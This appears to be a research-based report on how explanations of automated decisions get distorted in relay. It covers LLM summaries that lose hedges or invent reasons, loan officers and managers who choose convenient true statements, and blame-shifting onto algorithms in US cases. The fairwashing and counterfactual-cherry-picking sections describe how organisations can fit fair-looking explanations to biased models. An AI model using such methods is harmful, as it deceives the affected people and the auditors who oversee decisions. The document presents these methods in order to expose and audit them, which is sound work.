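When the models tested by Du and colleagues kept a finding, they kept its original degree of certainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the findings they kept into definite statements, such as changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". Telling the models to preserve hedges raised the share that kept their original certainty to as much as 63% in summaries for clinicians, but only to between 43% and 48% in those for patients. These figures are approximate, because a program labelled the findings with about 82% accuracy, and more than a third of the findings were firm negatives rather than hedged statements.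 One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the certainty of a phrase correctly 78% of the time when asked directly, so it seems that models can often recognise a hedge and still drop it.

Summaries can also drop the limits on whom a finding covers, turning "three in ten such borrowers defaulted" into "such borrowers default". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broader if it dropped a quantity, moved from the past tense to the present or turned a result into a recommendation. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by experts. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the articles,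 so a text can be made much shorter without broadening its claims.

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely on average. Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in about 70% of cases, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broadly they generalised.

An explanation may be most likely to lose its statements of uncertainty when the listener is upset. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 research that found language models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious.

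A shortened explanation can turn a correlation into a cause. Dana's attribution describes what raised her score, but it does not show that high balances make people default. Among past borrowers, illness may have caused both the debts and the missed payments. Dana ran up her balances while she was ill and off work, so if she has recovered, they may be a poor guide to whether she will default. If she is told only that people with similar balances have defaulted more often, she can reply that her case is different, but that reply sounds like an excuse if she is told that high balances cause default.

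*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that language models may make this mistake when they turn attributions into prose. Scientists make it too. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a trained classifier on 81,132 conclusions from observational studies, which often can't establish causes, and found a causal claim in 31% of them. It also cites research showing that general readers often struggle to distinguish "may cause" from "is associated with". Someone passing on an explanation is therefore probably wasting effort if they agonise over those two phrases, and would do better to avoid unhedged causal verbs such as "make" and "lead to".

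Van den Bulck and colleagues found that small models often presented a factor that had helped someone as a reason for turning them down, an error the researchers call a plausible falsehood. GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B did this with 51% to 59% of favourable factors, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some of the errors followed common sense where the prediction model had not. In the employment data, having one to five years' experience counted in an employee's favour. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them, reasoning that more experience goes with more commitment. Women were more likely than men to have one to five years' experience, so these errors affected them more. GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important factor had helped or hurt for 70% of men but only 37% of women.

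Models also invented reasons when they had none to report. In a third of the student cases, all three listed factors counted in the student's favour, although the student had been selected for remedial classes. Two models told students in this group who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Like the Dutch officers with an unexplained red square, the models had been given a result without a reason for it. Comparing each student with one who had only just passed, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend for credit decisions, would probably have given the models true reasons to report.

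Software can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had a language model read a finished explanation and extract each factor's rank, direction and value. A simple program compared these with the original table, and the model rewrote any explanation that didn't match. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, unfaithful explanations fell from 30 in 100 to 3. When the researchers added a step to make the text flow better, the factors' order became less accurate in four of the five datasets. The comparison also accepts a factor mentioned without its value and doesn't check for lost uncertainty or causal claims.

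### Which change does the most harm

None of these studies measured what happened to the people who received the altered explanations, so we can only argue about which changes do the most harm. For someone refused a loan, invented detail is probably the worst. If the officer mentions only her card balances, Dana has a true reason and could get the loan by paying them down, though waiting would be cheaper. After the invented remark about her income, she worked extra shifts and was refused again. An invented reason also sounds complete, so nothing prompts her to ask for another.

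Leaving out a detail can do as much damage if that detail is the one that is wrong, such as the balance on the card Dana has paid off. For patients, losing the uncertainty may well do the most damage, because someone might agree to an operation after a doctor describes a "possible" tumour as definite. Presenting a correlation as a cause matters most when people plan to change their behaviour because of it, as some participants in Jin and colleagues' study did.

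### With two minutes or two lines

When space is short, it is usually better to give fewer reasons than to describe all of them more vaguely. "Debt and credit activity" covers both of Dana's factors but gives her nothing to check. The officer could instead say, "Your card balances ($9,200 in February) and four recent credit applications put you over our limit. Neither would have done so alone." From the date, Dana can see that the file is older than the payment she made in March. This version leaves out smaller reasons, but the officer can add in a few words that there were others.

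The order of the reasons is also a choice. Starting with the largest contribution reflects how the score arose and suits a letter that must state the principal reasons. On the telephone, the officer might start with whatever Dana can most easily correct or change. Here that is the applications, because she only has to wait. She could then mistake them for the main reason, so he should say that the balances counted for more.

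He can also read out the wording on his screen or put it in his own words. Reading it out prevents the drift that Moussaïd and colleagues observed, but it only helps if the customer understands the wording, and she might not know what "level of debt" means. Using his own words works well in a conversation where she can ask what he means, provided he keeps the recorded reasons in front of him.

A language model is the cheapest way to cut thousands of letters to length. The evidence favours using one of the stronger models, giving it a short, fixed list of reasons, and comparing every draft with the source before sending it. Telling the model to be accurate does not replace that comparison. Someone should also read a sample for dropped hedges and causal claims, which the comparison does not cover.

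If the screen shows no reason, the officer may be tempted to guess, because customers want an answer and the Dutch managers found predictions without reasons of little use. He can avoid misleading Dana by saying, "The system doesn't show me why, but I'll ask someone who can find out," though this will disappoint her and take up a colleague's time.

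## Stopping reasons from being recast to suit the teller

An officer who has the right reasons on his screen and enough time to give them may still prefer to give others, perhaps to avoid an argument, keep a customer or protect his employer from a complaint. He can do this without saying anything false, so checking each of his sentences against the source explanation won't reveal it.

### Misleading with true sentences

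Suppose the officer who calls Dana sold her one of her credit cards last year. Her card balances were the main reason for her score, but he would rather not discuss the cards. He tells her, "Your recent credit applications counted against you." That is true, but Dana asked why the bank refused her, so she will take his answer as the main reason.

The bank can make a similar choice before the officer sees anything. Explanation methods often give conflicting results, so the bank may have several defensible explanations and can choose the least awkward one.

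People can also give a respectable reason for a decision they made for a different reason. Suppose the model gives another applicant a 15% risk, well under the bank's limit, and the officer refuses him because of his accent. The applicant's card balances are a little high, so the officer gives those as the reason. The balances are in fact high, and a colleague would accept the explanation, but the officer has approved people who owed more.

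The officer may even believe his own account. Experiments suggest that officials and managers often accept or reject algorithmic advice for reasons they would not think to mention.

### Officials who follow advice they already agree with

Much of the early concern about officials and algorithms was about automation bias, or deferring to a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it in the Netherlands, along with selective adherence. Participants assessed schoolteachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed a human expert had, so the experiment gave no sign of automation bias.

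A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference to this bias.

The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the design with civil servants. They ran this third experiment shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The effect may instead be weaker among officials, or less reliable than it appeared in the second experiment.

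A later experiment tested professional judgement rather than ethnic stereotypes. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios, such as a robbery at a cash machine, in which a mock AI system advised them where to intercept the suspects. Some of the advice was what officers would expect, such as waiting near the motorway, and some was not. Officers rated their trust in the expected advice at about 5.3 on a seven-point scale. They rated the unexpected advice 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, but the explanations had no statistically significant effect. Average trust in the unexpected advice was still above the midpoint of the scale, so the paper's conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought is stronger than its figures support.

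*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites similar evidence from real courts. In a 2024 study of algorithmic advice on sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants' age, race, employment and marital status all predicted when judges would depart from the advice. This doesn't prove prejudice, since a judge may have a lawful reason to consider someone's job. But an explanation of the algorithm's advice would have left out something that helped determine the sentence.

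People don't always resist advice, though. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants with the help of simulated AI systems that preferred some races to others. The participants followed even moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that without AI, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that in a Commission experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair. An auditor therefore can't assume that staff will either defer to AI or resist it, and needs to look at what they do.

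Selective adherence makes misleading explanations easy to give. Imagine a caseworker whose system flags two benefit claimants as possible frauds. She refuses the first and tells him, "The system found a high risk." She approves the second, whom she finds more sympathetic, and tells him, "I looked at your file myself." Both statements are true, but neither claimant learns that her sympathy made the difference, and the first has no reason to suspect that she could have set the warning aside.

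People may even choose an AI system based on whether they like its conclusions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from several AI advisers and then chose advisers for new tasks. Their preferences shifted towards advisers whose recommendations had matched their values, even when the alternative was an adviser whose reasons had matched those values but whose recommendations had not. They made this later choice from memory and impressions, as a busy department might after a short trial.

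### Managers who use the algorithm for good news

Managers have another motive to choose when to listen to an algorithm, because they must keep working with the people they rate. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys studied this in an experiment published in *The Accounting Review*. According to UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, 242 experienced managers evaluated an imaginary employee with the help of an algorithm that scored customer relationships. The researchers randomly varied whether the algorithm recommended a high or a low rating. They also varied how much control the managers had. Some could change nothing, some could adjust the final score, and some could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback.

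The experiment measured whether managers used the algorithm, not how far they moved its ratings. About 60% used it when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. Letting them adjust the calculation raised the use of low ratings to 63%, which closed the gap. The researchers attribute this to managers feeling they understood the algorithm better, rather than to the control itself.

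Managers' reluctance to use low ratings was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was flawed. An abstract of what appears to be an earlier version, *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, states that the wish to maintain the relationship caused the effect. The employee was imaginary, so managers might have been even more reluctant with someone they actually worked with.

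The managers did not have to explain the ratings to anyone, but suppose one did. The system rates an employee 2 out of 5 for customer relationships, but her manager gives her a 4 and quotes the warmest comment in her file, "Customers say you're a pleasure to deal with." The employee leaves the meeting pleased, gets no training and asks for none. A year later a new manager gives her a 2. Humphreys warns that underperforming employees can go on this way until a new manager arrives.

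Supervisors can slant the wording of an appraisal as well as its scores. In an experiment reported in *Narratives in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Stubbs found that supervisors wrote more or less favourable evaluations depending on their incentives. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, supervisors' ratings were more lenient and less informative when they determined workers' bonuses. Paying supervisors for accuracy reduced the leniency, which suggests that employers should judge managers partly on how accurate their ratings are.

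Letting managers adjust the calculation needs more care, because a manager who wants to spare someone could give extra weight to whatever that person does well. Greater use of the algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate ratings. An employer could reduce this risk by having each manager set the weights for the whole team before seeing anyone's score. The explanation should also include the weights the manager chose, since they affect the rating.

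### Fitting a fair explanation to an unfair model

An organisation can recast the reasons it gives thousands of people at once. One way to do this is fairwashing, which means creating the false impression that a model is fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed how in *Fairwashing* (2019), using a program called LaundryML. The program leaves the unfair model unchanged and searches for short lists of if-then rules that give nearly the same answers as the model but treat two groups more equally. The organisation can then present one of these lists as its explanation.

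A list of rules can match nearly all of a model's decisions and still understate the gap between groups. Suppose a model approves 40 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. If the rules turn down three of the approved men and approve four more women, the totals become 37 and 31, and the gap shrinks to 6 points. The rules still agree with the model on 193 of the 200 applicants, or 96.5%, so almost everyone who checked the rules against their own result would find a match.

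The researchers got similar results with US census records, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model favoured men by 13 points. LaundryML found rules that agreed with the model 91% of the time but had a gap of under 6 points. An auditing tool ranked being male as the second most important input to the model but the least important in the rules. The method worked less well on criminal records from Florida, where it cut the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but the rules matched the model only 75% of the time.

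Fairwashing the explanation of a single decision is even easier, because the rules only have to reproduce the model's decision for one person and look fair among people similar to that person. In the census data, the researchers tested 2,634 women whom the model had rejected and whose closest matches it had treated unequally. At the program's strongest fairness setting, they found rules for each woman that reproduced her rejection and showed no gap.

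In the 2019 study, rules fitted to a group of complainants matched the model slightly less well for other people, and an auditor could look for that drop as a possible warning sign. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that fairwashed explanations could also rationalise later decisions about new people, and could even transfer to other models, so a good fit on new cases doesn't prove that an explanation is honest. They proposed measuring how much unfairness can vary among explanations that all match the model closely. If it varies widely, an auditor can learn little from a close match about whether the model is fair.

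A company can choose a convenient explanation using ordinary software. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compared counterfactual explanations for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only an entry about a bank account, and another changed only the entry for other investments. A third changed all 14 recorded details, including the applicant's sex. A lender could switch between such algorithms, alter their settings or, if an algorithm is partly random, rerun it until it produces an explanation the lender likes. Each explanation would be technically correct, but a lender that doesn't want an applicant to return could pick the one with the change she would find hardest to make.

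Goethals and her co-authors are concerned with providers who deliberately choose explanations to avoid liability, act on their own beliefs or increase profits. They also cite research showing that most developers choose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. A pattern of convenient explanations may therefore have developed without anyone planning it.

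### Does opposed interest make explanations useless?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this problem has no technical fix. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering a customer who suspects discrimination. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so every explanation method has to make assumptions about what counts as a reason. The bank chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. With that much choice, a bank can find an explanation that suits it, and an outsider has no correct explanation to compare it with.

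They add that an outsider must be able to run the model on test cases even to check whether an explanation matches it. Someone with that access could test directly whether the model discriminates, and would do better to ignore the bank's explanations.

This argument is convincing for discrimination. Dana can learn almost nothing from her own reasons, however accurate, about how the model treats other people, and the fairwashing experiments show that a plausible set of rules proves little. The argument is weaker for her other needs. An explanation can be false even if there is no uniquely true one, as when the officer blamed her income, which the model never used. Testing the model for discrimination also would not have found the old balance on the card she had already paid off. The bank's interests partly overlap with hers, since it gains nothing by refusing a good borrower because of old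 data.

The bank also has less freedom if it must choose the method, settings and reference applicants before it sees the cases, and log every later change. It could still choose a method that makes it look good, but it couldn't pick a different one for each awkward case. A regulator or auditor can insist on a consistent choice even though, as Bordt and colleagues rightly say, no choice is uniquely correct.

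Their analysis treats the organisation as a single party, but the officer or manager who passes on an explanation has interests too, and these may conflict with the employer's. The officer who disliked an accent is hiding his reason from the bank as well as from the applicant, and rules about explanation software won't stop him.

### Telling tact from distortion

Choosing what to say is also part of explaining well. A manager should word a poor rating differently for a nervous trainee than for a sales director. Bordt and colleagues accept that many explanations are useful when both sides want the same thing, because the explainer can pick the most helpful one. If staff had to repeat every recorded reason in a fixed order, their explanations would be longer and colder, and probably harder to understand.

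So a better test is whether the affected person would contest the decision, or act differently, if she knew the omitted reason, rather than whether the relayer changed the explanation. If she would, leaving the reason out distorted the explanation, even if the relayer meant it kindly. Otherwise, he was being tactful, provided everything he said was true.

Dana's officer fails this test when he mentions her recent applications but not her card balances. If she knew about the balances, she could ask which ones the bank had used and discover that one was out of date. He would pass if he began by saying he was sorry, gave both reasons and left out a third that had barely moved the score. Similarly, a manager can tell an employee that "customers would like to hear back from you sooner" instead of saying that she came second to last in her team. This is tact if she also learns that her rating is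 low and will cost her a bonus, but it becomes distortion if she goes home thinking the rating was fine.

The person passing on the explanation is badly placed to apply this test, because they may have the most to gain from deciding that a reason didn't matter. An organisation could instead find two groups of people in a similar position to the person affected, show one group the full explanation and the other the shortened one, and ask both what they would do next. Their answers would be hypothetical, but a large difference between the groups would show that the omission mattered.

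The test can also demand too much, since some people would contest any decision and others would act on a reason they had misunderstood. It should therefore count only responses that the omitted reason would actually justify. Sometimes a relayer has a duty to withhold a reason, for example to protect a colleague who complained in confidence. He can then say there is something he cannot discuss, instead of offering a substitute reason.

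The test is still needed when people have a continuing relationship. Bordt and colleagues suggest that people have more incentive to explain truthfully when they will deal with each other again, because a false explanation would make others trust them less. But the managers in Lin, Cheng and Humphreys' experiment seem to have avoided low ratings for the sake of the relationship.

### Signs for an auditor

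One conversation will rarely reveal any of this. An auditor who has the source explanation, the decision and a record of what the relayer said can look for patterns across many cases:

- Stated reasons vary by relayer but not by case. Suppose a bank assigns refusals to its officers at random, and card balances are the leading reason in about 60% of each officer's cases. If one officer mentions balances to only 15% of his customers, the difference comes from him.
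- The stated reason did not stop other people. If an officer cites card balances when refusing one applicant but has approved several others who owed more, the balances probably didn't decide the matter.
- Overrides run in one direction. Managers may set aside mostly low ratings, or officials may follow warnings mainly about one ethnic group. Humphreys recommends that employers monitor for selective override.
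- An embarrassing reason is common in source explanations but almost never reaches the people affected.
- Someone ran the explanation tool several times, or changed its settings, before sending a letter. Goethals and colleagues note that switching between types of explanation from case to case may also stand out, because the formats look different.
- The reasons an organisation gives after a complaint differ from those it recorded when it made the decision.

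Each sign can have an innocent cause. One officer may handle more students, or may start with whatever the customer can most easily fix. Comparing similar cases, or cases assigned at random, removes much of this doubt, but an officer with only a dozen refusals a year will not have enough cases to compare.

None of these comparisons will expose a fairwashed explanation that the organisation gives consistently. To detect one, the auditor has to run the model on test cases and compare its results for different groups. Running the model won't reveal that an officer refused someone because of their accent. To detect that, the auditor has to compare the officer's decision with the model's recommendation. An auditor who suspects both problems needs access to the model and to the officers' decisions.

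## Saying who decided, and not blaming the algorithm

An officer can accurately give a customer every reason for a decision and still mislead her about who made it. If he says the computer refused her, she may think there is nobody to argue with. If he says a colleague reviewed her file when the colleague only clicked "agree", she may think someone weighed her case. Organisations in the United States have faced disputes over both kinds of answer.

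### Staff who pointed to the computer

Until 2016, Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, had 56 hours of state-funded home care a week. Assessors had used their own judgement to set hours, but that year the state switched to an algorithm. An assessor questioned Dobbs, typed in her answers and told her she would get 32 hours. When people asked why their hours had been cut, assessors blamed the computer, as Lecher (2018) reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*.

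The assessors were partly right, because they no longer set the hours, but state officials had chosen the algorithm and could correct it. It sorted people using about 60 items of information, and a slightly different score on a few of them could reduce someone's hours by dozens a month. A legal aid lawyer's challenge revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly and had given hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. An assessor who said only that the computer had decided gave people no indication that anyone could check the software.

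In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter about the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs. His credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Staff could not tell the couple the reason for the difference and said it was the algorithm.

New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). When the regulator asked about the decisions behind individual complaints, the bank could explain them with ordinary facts such as debts and credit history. But the regulator criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

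So the bank had reasons, but the staff who dealt with customers did not know them. These staff may have blamed the algorithm only because they knew nothing else to say, but their answer still helped turn a difference the bank could explain into a public accusation of sexism.

### UnitedHealth says people decided

In a lawsuit that began in November 2023, customers of the US health insurer UnitedHealth blame an algorithm, while the company says people decided. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

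The algorithm, nH Predict, comes from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth says the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision, as *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) notes.

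The case now depends on UnitedHealth's promise to customers, in its plan documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' other legal claims, but the judge let them argue that the company had broken this promise, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

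In that March 2026 order, a magistrate judge also ruled on which evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. The company objected that one question rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict made coverage decisions, and the judge left that dispute for later. She ordered the company to produce documents on whether the tool's designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company's internal AI review board oversaw it, and how naviHealth evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care. She did not require the source code.

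Source code could show how the tool reached a number of days, but not whether a reviewer was free to depart from that number. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites reporting by the news site STAT that in 2023 naviHealth set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, a doctor's signature on a denial would be weak evidence that the doctor had made the decision.

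The lawsuit is also the source of the widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had the strongest cases, so the figure cannot be applied to denials in general.

No court has ruled on who made the decisions. In the latest entry, the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its formal answer to the complaint. The company wanted to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops customers from challenging prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that they overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review they were promised. Under the court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial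 Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of customers, and the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because in September the court told both sides to propose new ones.

The three disputes suggest that organisations and their staff name whichever decision-maker is easier to defend. An employee facing an upset customer may say the machine decided, while a company whose contract promised human decisions will say that people did.

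### Evidence that people use machines as cover

Judges may follow an algorithm partly because it protects them from blame for bad outcomes. Albright found that, in Kentucky bail decisions, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases, according to Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. She suggests that judges expected to be blamed less if a released defendant reoffended when the algorithm had recommended leniency. The pattern could also be explained by judges finding the advice persuasive.

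*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured responsibility more directly. The researchers first surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers, 23% of whom worked at organisations that already listed AI agents on their staff or workflow charts. About a week later, they gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. Every group reviewed the same documents, but some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft them, while others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, or from Alex, a human employee.

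Across the 813 managers in the analysis, labelling the AI an "AI employee" rather than an AI tool made no significant difference to any main outcome. The label did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. When these managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents, the "AI employee" label led them to give themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI about 8 more. They also scored about 16% lower on the accuracy of their reviews and were more likely to ask for someone else to check the work (up 22 percentage points from 50%).

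The researchers point out that an organisation cannot discipline software, so nobody may be held accountable when responsibility is assigned to an AI employee. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

The subgroup result needs caution because, if 23% of the 813 managers came from such organisations, the subgroup had fewer than 200 people spread over three labels. The researchers found no sign that firm size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, but organisations that put AI on their charts may differ in other ways. Still, calling the system a tool carries little risk for an employer.

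People might have more reason to hand over responsibility when a decision is unpleasant. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to decide on either promotions or dismissals, and let them delegate the decision to an algorithm. Participants showed some tendency to delegate dismissals more than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they had tried the algorithm first and how much they trusted it. Their general reluctance to use an algorithm outweighed any wish to avoid blame.

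### Evidence that machines make poor scapegoats

Managers can plausibly blame an adviser only if their superior would accept that the adviser was responsible. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested this with experienced managers who had to forecast sales. Each manager received a forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI system. The researchers also varied whether the manager could plausibly blame the adviser, reasoning that a superior would accept a respected expert or a sophisticated AI with a good record as an excuse, but not a trainee or a crude statistical tool.

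In a 2023 study of a specialised forecasting system, managers who could share responsibility cared about doing so as well as about getting the forecast right. They preferred to share it with a human unless they saw the AI as socially competent, measured by how easy it seemed to interact with. Managers might therefore find it easier to blame a system that converses fluently than one that only prints a score. The study's age and its focus on forecasting make it a poor guide to how managers treat today's conversational models.

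Managers may even feel more responsible when the advice comes from an algorithm rather than from colleagues. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business in Poland, describes three experiments with more than 400 managers, who faced a dilemma about using sensitive personal information to choose between job candidates. Managers took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation if an algorithm had recommended it than if the human resources department had. The difference disappeared when the decision broke no ethical norm. The university's explanation is that managers can assume human resources specialists had good grounds for their recommendation, but cannot share moral responsibility with software in that way.

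Two of the university's researchers, Gaczek and Leszczyński, found something similar in marketing. Managers working with AI felt more responsible for ethically questionable decisions and became less willing to make them. They were also blamed more for bad outcomes if they had relied directly on AI recommendations than if they had relied on a human team that used AI tools. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, in which the university reports these findings, suggests that part of the effect may come from the novelty of AI, in which case it could fade.

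In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues ran four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants imagined either two people or a person and an AI processing bank loans together. The pair did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't indicate which of them was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a person 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

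This happened both when participants judged someone else and when they imagined being that person, even though imagining it gave them a strong motive to blame the machine. The difference seemed to arise because they saw the AI as less autonomous. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

Ozer and colleagues registered their predictions for two experiments on how the public would evaluate a judge's decision. In the scenario, the judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, the judge follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The researchers expected people to blame the judge less for following an algorithm's mistaken advice and more for ignoring its correct advice.

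Neither prediction held. In the first experiment, which pooled two samples totalling about 2,800 Americans, people blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Rejecting the algorithm's advice added about 6 points. The source of the advice, whether an algorithm, a probation officer or both, made no significant difference. People did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, the algorithm made no significant difference to how much people blamed the judge.

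Some respondents thought a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected the duty to use independent judgement. "They hold the office," one wrote. But respondents who strongly trusted experts blamed the judge more for rejecting the algorithm's advice. An official who answers mainly to such people would have some reason to follow the advice to avoid blame.

### What people feel, what others think and what they say

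These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things: whether the person making a decision feels responsible for it, whether other people blame him for it, and whether he tells the affected person that he or the machine decided. Any of these can change without the others. A loan officer may feel responsible for a refusal even though he told the applicant that the computer decided. Feeling responsible could even make him more eager to say so.

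Wiles and colleagues measured what managers felt, Ozer and colleagues measured what onlookers thought, and Nyilasy and colleagues measured both, as the Poznań marketing research also appears to have done. The studies of bail, sales forecasts and staffing measured how people used advice, and the researchers inferred why. None of these studies recorded what anyone said to the person affected.

Kentucky's judges may have followed lenient recommendations because they expected to be blamed less for doing so, even if the public in Ozer and colleagues' experiments would not have blamed them any less. Some of the findings are therefore compatible, since the judges could have misjudged the public.

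The studies also made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared working with an AI to working with a person, whereas Wiles and colleagues compared calling the same AI an employee to calling it a tool, and found a drop in responsibility when it was called an employee. A manager could therefore feel more responsible when working with an AI than with a colleague, but a little less so once her company gives the AI a name and a place on the organization chart.

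Answer scales also affect how people assign blame. When managers have 100 points to divide, every point they give the AI leaves one fewer for the other parties. Ozer and colleagues asked about each party separately, so people could blame the algorithm without excusing the judge. The second method seems closer to how blame works, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same accident.

The best evidence of what staff say aloud is still cases such as Arkansas and the Apple Card, along with the shop cashiers who blamed self-checkout machines. These cases show that staff do blame the technology, but they came to light because someone complained, so they cannot show how often it happens. Experiments find that managers feel responsible, but an organisation should not assume from this that its staff are candid about who decided.

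### How people take bad news from a machine

Blaming the algorithm for a decision may work on the person affected. Chao and Choi ran six experiments with more than 2,500 people, including business students in Asia and working adults from the United States and elsewhere. Participants imagined a workplace dispute with a bonus or promotion at stake, such as one over a colleague who had taken credit for their work. They then learned that either a manager or an AI system had decided for or against them.

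Participants thought good news was equally fair from a human or an AI, but they thought bad news was fairer from the AI because it seemed less emotional and therefore more impartial. This made them more willing to accept the decision. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often copy human biases.

Maasland and Weißmüller, however, cite a 2020 study by Newman and colleagues in which people thought algorithms' staffing decisions were less fair than human ones, for both promotions and layoffs, although the gap was smaller for layoffs. The Arkansas patients and the Apple Card customers also objected to what the computer had done. Their own care or money was at stake, while Chao and Choi's participants were imagining a dispute.

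If the effect is real, it makes a false attribution more harmful. Suppose a bank officer turns a man down because of his accent and tells him the system made the decision. The man may accept the refusal as impartial and drop an appeal he would have won. The officer avoids an argument, and the bank gets fewer complaints, which it may take as a sign that its decisions are fair. Chao and Choi similarly warn employers not to use the effect to nudge people into accepting unfair outcomes.

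### Blaming the nearest person

An organisation that forbids its staff to blame the computer can leave them to take the blame for the computer's failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots, although the design of the systems had contributed.

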